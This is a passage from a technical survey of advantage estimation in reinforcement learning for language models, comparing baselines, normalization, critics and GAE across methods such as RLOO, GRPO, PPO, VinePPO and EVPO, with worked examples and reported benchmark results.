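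Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the RLOO gradient as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(s_i - s_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

Each pair of responses therefore pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring one, in proportion to the difference in reward, so the overall level of the scores does not affect the estimate. By standard statistical theory, the variance of this pairwise form equals that of an estimator whose baseline is the exact expected reward, plus a remainder that falls as $1/G^2$.

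Even for modest groups, RLOO's variance is close to that of a baseline equal to the exact expected reward. For A and B, with rewards of 9 and 8, the exact baseline gives a variance of $0.0576/G$. RLOO's variance is 28% higher with two responses, 9% higher with four and 4% higher with eight. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no baseline depending only on the prompt does better as groups grow large, but they assume that the squared length of the score function is uncorrelated with the reward. The expected reward is the optimal baseline exactly when this assumption holds.

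For a fixed number of responses per batch, larger groups also mean fewer prompts, which increases the between-prompt noise that Choi and colleagues measured. This noise grows in proportion to $G$, while the penalty for a poor baseline falls as $1/G$. The best group size is therefore intermediate, and according to Zhou and colleagues it depends on the model and the training data but not on the budget or the number of steps.

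### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by $\sigma_R$ gives each prompt its own multiplier, which changes the objective. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A group of eight with four correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its advantages are +1 and −1. With seven correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. Liu and colleagues point out that prompts the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails gain weight relative to those it solves about half the time.

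For large groups we can write down the new objective. If the success rate on a prompt is $p$, the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Training then maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate. A small gain in success rate counts about five times as much at 99% as at 50%. This weighting may be reasonable, since a developer may want a model to become reliable on problems it already mostly solves. But the choice of reward doesn't imply it, and a bigger batch won't remove it.

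With a reward model, dividing by the standard deviation has different consequences, because the standard deviation measures how far apart the scores are. Scores of 7.3, 7.2, 7.1 and 7.0 give the same GRPO advantages as 10, 7, 4 and 1, even though under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 0.1 means that labelers prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. On prompts where all the responses are about equally good, most of the difference between scores may be error in the reward model, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies it.

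### Dividing by response length

The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Leaving out clipping, the gradient for one group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. Dividing by $|y_i|$ reduces the influence of long responses, whose gradients tend to be larger and noisier. It also ties the size of the update to something the policy controls.

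Take a prompt with a baseline of 0.5, so that correct answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5:

| Answer | Multiplier per token, 100 tokens | Multiplier per token, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.005 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong | −0.005 | −0.00125 |

Shorter correct answers get stronger reinforcement and longer wrong answers get a weaker penalty, so training favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones on problems the policy can't solve.

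The baseline is part of the reason. For a fixed baseline $b$, the amount subtracted from a response's reward is now $b/|y|$, which depends on the response, so it no longer averages to zero. The expected update is

$$\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R/|y|\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}\big[1/|y|\big]\Big)$$

and the second term rewards length whether or not the answer is correct. The first term favors short correct answers, so the net effect on average length depends on how often the policy succeeds.

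Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics showed a similar difference in length.

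This is a clear case of an estimator's bias affecting learned behavior. Although the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no term for length, the choice of divisor changed how much the model wrote when it was wrong. The formula predicts the direction of this change, which would vary from run to run if noise were the cause. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the length divisor alone.

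The divisor could also explain part of the steady growth in response length seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. The lengths that Liu and colleagues report for the model don't settle the question. Its wrong answers averaged about 8,200 characters and its correct ones about 5,000, a ratio of 1.65, but the base model had a ratio of 1.67 before any reinforcement learning. Harder problems get longer answers and more wrong ones, so long wrong answers aren't evidence of bias by themselves.

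Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in all five open-source implementations of the older algorithm PPO that they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless. Models trained on human preferences with such software may have the same bias, combined with any tendency of the reward model to score long responses higher.

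Another fix is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, as in DAPO, the GRPO variant used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025). Every token then has the same divisor, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a lighter penalty per token than a short one in the same group. But tokens in a group of long responses still get less weight than tokens in a group of short ones.

### Groups with identical rewards

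If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. For right-or-wrong rewards, a group of $G$ has this outcome with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the probability that all succeed or all fail is 0.8% at a success rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. The last two figures also apply to success rates of 0.1 and 0.01, respectively. As the policy improves beyond a success rate of 0.5, a growing share of computation goes to groups that provide no learning signal. Doubling the group to sixteen responses reduces the 43% to 19% but also doubles the computation per group.

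Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong contribute no gradient, but they don't bias RLOO because larger updates from mixed groups offset them on average. A prompt with a success rate of 0.99 therefore produces rare, relatively large updates instead of frequent small ones. Groups with no gradient still waste samples, so DAPO keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

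This filter's effect on the objective depends on what replaces the discarded groups. If the software draws new prompts until the batch is full, the expected RLOO gradient grows in magnitude but keeps its direction, because the discarded groups would have added zero. If the software instead keeps sampling groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, a prompt with a success rate of 0.9 gets about 1.8 times the weight it would have without the filter, while one with a rate of 0.5 is hardly affected.

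Exact ties are rare with a reward model, which gives nearly every response a slightly different score. They are more common when an AI judge grades responses on a short scale, such as 1 to 5.

### Sampling more where rewards vary

A prompt's success rate also determines how noisy its gradient is. A reward of 1 or 0 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at a success rate of one half. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, carry this through to the gradient. With rewards of +1 and −1 and $n$ responses to the prompt, they find

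$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{(n-1)\,4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n^2}$$

The two differ by a factor of $(1-1/n)^2$, as expected if one estimator is $1-1/n$ times the other. The term $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the *lengths* of the responses' gradients. The derivation replaces each gradient with its length and assumes that these lengths are uncorrelated with the rewards. Ignoring direction is a serious simplification, because the formula would give a variance of zero if all the gradients had the same length but pointed in different directions. The dependence on $p(1-p)$ is more trustworthy, because the ordinary variance formula also gives it when the squared lengths are unrelated to the reward.

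Since the noise differs between prompts, giving each the same number of responses is inefficient. If $\sigma_Z$ is the same for all prompts, the split with the least total RLOO variance makes $n-1$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Consider 16 responses to share between two prompts:

| Success rates | Best split | Reduction in variance compared with 8 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 10 and 6 | 6% |
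| 0.5 and 0.99 | 13 and 3 | 31% |

The gain is small unless some prompts are close to solved or close to hopeless.

The trainer doesn't know the success rates before sampling, so Nguyen and colleagues predict them. Their method, VIP, fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to recent results, assuming that similar prompts have similar success rates. It then uses the model's predictions to divide the budget. They report that VIP gave better results on mathematics and information retrieval than equal or rule-of-thumb allocation.

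Minimizing noise does not always maximize learning. A prompt that the policy solves one time in a hundred has low variance because nearly every sample fails, so VIP's objective favors giving it few responses. But a success on such a prompt may be the most useful training signal, and only about 3% of three-response groups will contain one.

### One response per prompt

Group baselines also cause delays, because no response's advantage can be computed until the slowest response in the group finishes. Several recent methods return to sampling a single response per prompt and get the baseline from another source.

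Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, take it from the past. Their method, SPO, stores a running estimate $\hat v$ of the success rate for every training prompt. When the prompt comes up and its response earns a reward $r$, SPO computes

$$A = r - \hat v_{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat v_{\text{new}} = \hat v_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - \hat v_{\text{old}})$$

The advantage uses the estimate from before the update, which can't depend on the current response, so subtracting it adds no bias. The rate $\eta$ increases when the policy has moved far, in KL divergence, since it last answered that prompt, because old results are then less informative about current performance.

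A stale estimate adds variance, but so does averaging over a small group. If the true success rate has risen to 0.6 and the stored estimate is still 0.4, its squared error is 0.04. The average of seven other responses has an expected squared error of $0.6 \times 0.4 / 7 = 0.034$, which is only slightly lower.

SPO divides advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch, so it doesn't reweight prompts within the batch as GRPO does. But it selects prompts with uncertain outcomes more often, which also reweights them. A prompt with an estimated success rate of 0.5 is nearly four times as likely to be selected as one at 0.99.

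Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. SPO scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO on five hard benchmarks, with the largest gain, 7.3 points, on BRUMO 2025. Xu and Ding attribute the improvement to the baseline and the normalization. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven completion times, SPO trained 4.35 times faster because it didn't have to wait for groups of responses to finish.

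Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, take the baseline from other prompts in the same batch. The simplest version of this idea is REINFORCE++, which subtracts the average reward of the batch. That average is a poor guide for prompts much easier or harder than the rest. BASIS uses a different weighted average for each prompt $i$:

$$b_i = \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{V_iV_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{k\neq i}V_k^2/\sigma_k^2}$$

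Here $V_j$ is the success rate on prompt $j$, and $\sigma_j^2 = V_j(1-V_j)$ is the variance of the reward on that prompt. These weights give the smallest error of any that keep the estimate unbiased.

The formula needs the prompts' success rates to estimate any one of them, so BASIS starts with rough values, which it gets by sampling responses to every prompt from the starting model before training. It then assumes that training raises the log odds of success by the same amount on every prompt, and at each step it fits that amount to the current rewards. A prompt that began at 20% would have a rough estimate of 40% after a rise of 1 in the log odds, and 65% after a rise of 2. BASIS fits the rise to the same batch, so the baseline depends slightly on the responses it is used for. Gong and colleagues note that fitting the rise to the previous batch would avoid this.

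On a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, the BASIS baseline had 69% less squared error than the REINFORCE++ one, measured against the average of 256 responses per prompt. It was also more accurate than the average of a group of eight. Gong and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO and two of its variants, GPG and GSPO, using 512 responses per step throughout. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks:

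| Baseline | Responses per prompt | Steps | GRPO | GPG | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 8 | 300 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| None | 1 | 300 | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.8 |
| Batch average (REINFORCE++) | 1 | 300 | 43.1 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| BASIS | 1 | 150 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 48.1 |

BASIS performed nearly as well as the groups of eight with half as many responses during training and roughly half the training time. That saving doesn't account for the responses it needs from the starting model. The single-response runs also covered eight times as many prompts per step, so the runs differed in more than their baselines. Even with that advantage, the batch average did worse than the group average in all three columns.

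Runs with no baseline collapsed under GRPO and GPG. The GRPO run ended up worse than the untrained model on tests of coding, general knowledge and following instructions, averaging 60.9 against 68.2, so a bad baseline can evidently do more than slow training down. But leaving out the baseline did fairly little harm under GSPO, which still reached 45.8. GSPO differs from GRPO mainly in computing one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.

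Nearly all of these results come from tasks with checkable answers, but Gong and colleagues also ran a small test with a reward model on human preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. BASIS reached higher training rewards late in the run than plain REINFORCE or REINFORCE++, each with one response per prompt.

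## Learned critics and the trade of variance for bias

A critic is a second neural network that estimates the value function. It gives each token in a response its own baseline, whereas group averages and stored success rates give every token the same one. The critic's predictions can also replace part of the observed reward, which is known as bootstrapping. A critic used only as a baseline adds no bias, however inaccurate it is. Bootstrapping can reduce the variance further, but it biases the gradient when the predictions are wrong.

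### How PPO trains its critic

Most early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic usually starts as a copy of the initial policy or of the reward model, with an output layer that produces one number at every token. Write $V(s_t)$ for this number, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens before position $t$. After each batch, the trainer adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

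$$\big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

where $G_t$ is the reward that the response went on to earn from position $t$. Responses that begin the same way can end with different rewards, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those rewards. A well-trained critic therefore approximates the value function, although its target moves whenever the policy changes.

PPO charges the KL penalty token by token. The examples below leave it out, so $G_t$ is the final reward $R$ at every position.

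Critics take a lot of memory to train. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the critic and its optimizer need 112 GB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. A PPO trainer may have to hold four large networks in memory at once: the policy, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

### Mixing observed reward with predictions

PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyzed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and used to train simulated robots to walk. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction across one token:

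$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero until the last token, and the prediction after the last token is zero. If the predicted reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the policy adds a token, that token has a $\delta$ of 0.2. The advantage of a token is its own $\delta$ plus the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

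$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The full formula also contains a discount factor, which language model trainers commonly set to 1. The advantage is just the token's own $\delta$ when $\lambda$ is 0. When $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage becomes $R - V(s_t)$, the observed reward minus a baseline.

Suppose a response has four tokens and earns a reward of 1. The critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6.

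| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.44 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.25 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.58 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.4 after token 2. With $\lambda = 0$ the update makes this token less likely, but with the other two settings it makes the token more likely because the response ended well.

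If the expected reward did drop to 0.4, the token was a mistake and this response recovered by luck. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 then gives the correct advantage from a single sample, while $\lambda = 1$ needs many samples before the lucky and unlucky endings average out to −0.3. But if the critic is wrong and the expected reward was still 0.7, the token did no harm, and $\lambda = 0$ penalizes it in every batch. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because it can make training settle on a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

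### Which predictions cause bias

The prediction $V(s_t)$ depends only on the text before token $t$, so subtracting it adds no bias. Later predictions also depend on token $t$, so their errors can add bias. In $A_t$, the prediction made $k$ tokens later has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the observed reward has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. An error of −0.3 in the prediction after token 2 shifts that token's advantage by −0.3 when $\lambda$ is 0, by −0.015 when it is 0.95, and not at all when it is 1.

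Schulman and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased at $\lambda = 1$ regardless of the critic's accuracy, but at lower values only if the critic is accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 0.95 as a common choice in practice, with low bias. Low bias fits the four-token example, where the observed reward has 86% of the weight in the first token's estimate before the baseline is subtracted. But with 100 tokens still to come, the observed reward has only 0.6% of the weight, and the critic's predictions have the rest.

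### The case against critics in preference training

Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off with reward models trained on human preferences. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, setting $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward after training fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They concluded that reducing the variance further wasn't worth the bias.

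They also removed PPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went slightly better without it. Without clipping or bootstrapping, PPO reduces to what they call vanilla policy gradient, which uses the critic only as a baseline.

The table shows how often GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred each method's responses to the reference responses. The first column covers a summarization task, and the other two cover Anthropic's conversations.

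| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, no bootstrapping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | The other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses | Average of the other three | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

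Dropping bootstrapping and clipping helped in all three settings. Replacing the critic with a moving average of past rewards, the simplest baseline in the table, then did not hurt performance. RLOO did better than the moving average, though it also learned from several responses per prompt.

The Llama result may exaggerate the harm from bootstrapping. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, so the PPO run may have failed in a way that better tuning would fix. This almost fourfold difference in length also bears on whether the estimator affects behavior, because all the methods trained against the same reward model. But the methods differ in bias as well as variance, so the comparison doesn't show whether variance caused the difference.

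### Why critics fail on long responses

Ahmadian and colleagues limited prompts and responses to a few hundred tokens. Models trained to reason step by step write thousands, and standard PPO can collapse on responses that long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards. Soon after PPO training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward for a correct final answer did not depend on the response's length, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

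They traced part of the problem to how the critic is initialized. Developers often start it from a reward model, which has learned to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, even when the chance of success stays the same, and each rise adds to the advantages of the tokens before it.

Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 at every token for no good reason. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token followed by ten such rises gains 0.08 in advantage, and one followed by hundreds gains 0.2. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern of larger advantages for earlier tokens and concluded that it pushed the policy toward short responses. A similar drift could have shortened PPO's responses in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment, although neither group tested that.

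The other part of the problem is that the observed reward gets less weight at earlier positions. PPO software often trains the critic on targets that also use $\lambda = 0.95$, so at early positions the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions for later positions. If those are wrong, the final reward does little to correct them.

A critic that looks accurate overall can still be bad at judging individual steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues examined the critic of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model during PPO training on mathematics. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. They also sampled five next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated the true success rate after each one from 256 continuations. For most of training,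 the critic picked the best of the five barely more often than chance.

These two findings are compatible because a critic can explain most of the variation in rewards by telling easy problems from hard ones, while bootstrapping depends on differences between neighboring points in one response. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. A critic with errors around 0.1 can distinguish a problem with a 90% success rate from one with 20%, but still be useless for detecting a step that raises the rate from 50% to 53%.

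### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates the value function by sampling. The policy generates $K$ new continuations from each step of a solution, and their average reward replaces the critic's prediction. A step's advantage is the average reward after it minus the average reward before it. If four of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven of nine succeed after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of 0.33.

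This estimate is unbiased for any $K$, because each average has the true expected reward as its mean. Increasing $K$ only reduces the variance, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of variance alone. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on mathematics improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 3 to 9. However, each run had a fixed number of training responses, so the noisier runs may have just been learning more slowly and might have reached the same accuracy with more training.

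The extra sampling made each VinePPO update take up to twice as long as a PPO update for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third of the time for the smaller.

VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy, which is harder to explain as a difference in speed. The estimator seems to have changed what the model learned from the training problems. VinePPO removes the critic's bias and also changes the variance, so either could be responsible.

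### Correcting the critic

Yuan and colleagues kept the critic but trained it before the policy. They sampled responses from the frozen starting policy and fitted the critic to the observed rewards until its error was small. This stopped the collapse in length. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME, a math competition for high school students, was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the critic overfitted in the longest pretraining run.

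They also used separate settings of $\lambda$ for the two networks. The critic trained on observed rewards alone, with $\lambda = 1$, while the policy could still bootstrap. Plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and GRPO scored 35.8%. With both repairs, the results depended on the policy's setting:

| $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

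Some bootstrapping clearly helped in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues found that any amount hurt. Yuan and colleagues used much longer responses, a pretrained critic and verifiable rewards, any of which could explain the difference. They suggest that noise in the critic's targets does little harm because the critic is only fitting an average, but that noise does more harm when it feeds directly into the policy's updates.

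A fixed $\lambda$ still treats short and long responses differently. *VAPO* (2025), from the company ByteDance, sets it according to the number of tokens $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the policy bootstraps. For a long response, the observed reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, regardless of length. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for 100 tokens and 0.9998 for 10,000, and this weight is about 14% in both cases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than 10 points above the published result for DAPO, a GRPO variant. Training also used six other techniques, including critic pretraining and sampling several responses per problem, so the new $\lambda$ accounts for only part of the gain.

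### Deciding when to trust the critic

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use the explained variance to decide at each step whether the critic is worth using:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} = \frac{P_{\text{signal}} - P_{\text{error}}}{P_{\text{signal}} + P_{\text{noise}}}$$

$P_{\text{signal}}$ is how much the true expected reward varies between positions, $P_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the critic's errors, and $P_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance in the reward that no prediction could remove. Subtracting the same average at every position leaves all of the signal variance in the advantages, while subtracting the critic's prediction replaces it with the variance of the critic's errors. The critic therefore gives lower-variance advantages exactly when the explained variance is positive. If the signal is 0.04, the noise is 0.16 and the critic's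 error is 0.01, the explained variance is 0.15 and the critic is better. If the error rises to 0.09, the explained variance is −0.25 and the average is better.

Pan and colleagues' method, EVPO, computes this number for each batch and falls back on the average reward when it isn't positive. They trained Qwen2.5 models with verifiable rewards on two puzzle games, an online shopping task and mathematics:

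| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

These are the best validation scores from any point in training. Switching at zero also worked better than switching at 0.1 or 0.2 above or below zero. The theory isn't exact in practice, because the baseline is chosen using the rewards of the same responses it is applied to, which adds a small bias.

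A high explained variance doesn't conflict with the poor rankings that Kazemnejad and colleagues found, because EVPO uses the critic only as a baseline. A baseline only has to predict the general level of the reward, so the same critic could be a good baseline and a bad source of bootstrapped rewards.

Pan and colleagues also added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic in FrozenLake. Performance fell as the noise increased, and training collapsed at a standard deviation of 10, about 20 times the typical prediction. If the critic serves only as a baseline, as it does in their formulas, the noise raises the gradient's variance without changing its average. In that case, variance alone can make training collapse, although real critics are unlikely to be that noisy.

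### Cheaper predictions

Other methods keep the predictions but avoid training a full-sized critic. Choi and colleagues fit a linear regression on the policy's internal activations, which the model already computed while writing the response. To avoid bias, their method samples two responses per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other's activations. In tests with verifiable rewards, the regression was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the policy.

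Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, combine the prediction of a separate, frozen model with the average of a small group. With $k$ responses, rewards of 1 and −1, a prediction $V$ and a group average $\bar r$, the weight on the group average is

$$w = \frac{D}{D + 1/k}, \qquad D = \max\big(0,\ (\bar r - V)^2 - 1/k\big)$$

Suppose the model predicts 0 and there are four responses. If their average is 0.5, chance could easily explain the gap, so $w$ is 0 and the baseline is the prediction. If all four succeed, $D$ and $w$ are both 0.75, and the baseline moves to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues report gains over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. A prediction made before sampling doesn't bias the gradient, however wrong it is. The bias comes from the group average and the weight, because both depend on the rewards of the responses being updated. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it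 to the frozen model, and describe the method as accepting some bias in return for lower variance.

### Batch size and the direction of the gradient

Most comparisons of critics with group averages use a single batch size, but the choice of batch size can determine which method performs better. Larger batches reduce variance but not bias, so they should favor the less biased method. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO's and GRPO's advantage estimates at matched batch sizes, using the same policy update rule for both.

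Their analysis concerns the gradient's direction, because common optimizers largely ignore its length. It measures how well an estimate points along the true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient, so bias that changes the direction lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single-response estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The formula comes from treating a batch gradient as the average plus random noise. The noise doesn't change the expected component along the true gradient, but it multiplies the expected squared length by $1 + \nu/B$. Dividing the expected component by the root-mean-square length gives the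 formula.

As the batch grows, the cosine approaches $c$ and can't exceed it. GRPO's group average shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, so $c$ is 1 if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

To see how the two methods can trade places, suppose PPO has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1000$. These values are invented. The two cosines are equal when

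$$B = \frac{0.6^2 \times 1000 - 0.9^2 \times 100}{0.9^2 - 0.6^2} = \frac{360 - 81}{0.45} = 620$$

| Responses per batch | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With 64 responses, PPO's biased gradient is more useful than GRPO's, which is mostly noise. With 4,096, PPO has almost reached its maximum of 0.6, and GRPO's value is much higher. Bootstrapping less would raise both PPO's $c$ and its $\nu$. If they rose to 0.85 and 400, the crossover would move to about 4,550 responses.

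### How response length adds noise

Wei and colleagues also derived a limit on how fast the noise grows with length. Suppose the final reward lies between 0 and 1, and the average squared length of each token's score function is at most $C$. For plain REINFORCE on a response of $T$ tokens, with true gradient $g$,

$$\text{variance} \le C\,T, \qquad \nu \le \frac{C\,T}{\|g\|^2} - 1$$

The tokens' score functions are uncorrelated, so the average squared length of their sum is at most $CT$. Multiplying the sum by a reward of magnitude at most 1 can't increase this bound. Language models usually get one bounded reward at the end, so the bound grows linearly with $T$. If rewards instead accumulated at every token, the total could reach $T$, and the bound would grow as $T^3$.

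This is an upper bound, so the variance doesn't have to grow that fast. To check how fast it grows, Wei and colleagues measured gradients in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (balancing a pole) and HalfCheetah (running), with episodes of 5, 25 and 200 actions. In HalfCheetah, the variance of plain REINFORCE was about 2% of the bound at all three lengths, so it grew roughly in proportion to length. Between the shortest and longest episodes, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

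The cosine formula fitted these measurements well. Wei and colleagues computed a reference gradient from about two million episodes, estimated $c$ and $\nu$ at the largest batch size, and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. During HalfCheetah training, PPO always had a lower $c$ than GRPO, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

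### When the critic helped

The training results mostly followed this account. In Pendulum, when episodes had 5 actions, GRPO outperformed heavily bootstrapped PPO ($\alpha = 0.1$) at every batch size. With 25 actions, GRPO overtook PPO at 256 episodes per batch, and with 200 actions it did so only at 65,536 episodes per batch. In HalfCheetah, for the two longer episode lengths, lightly bootstrapped PPO ($\alpha = 1.5$) still outperformed GRPO at the largest batch size tested.

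In the control tasks, training without bootstrapping scored within 0.004 of training with light bootstrapping at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the critic's contribution in these tasks can therefore come from its use as a baseline, which adds no bias.

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on problems with checkable answers. For longer tasks, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, with hidden tests deciding the reward. The table gives average test scores, in percent:

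| Task | Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
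| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
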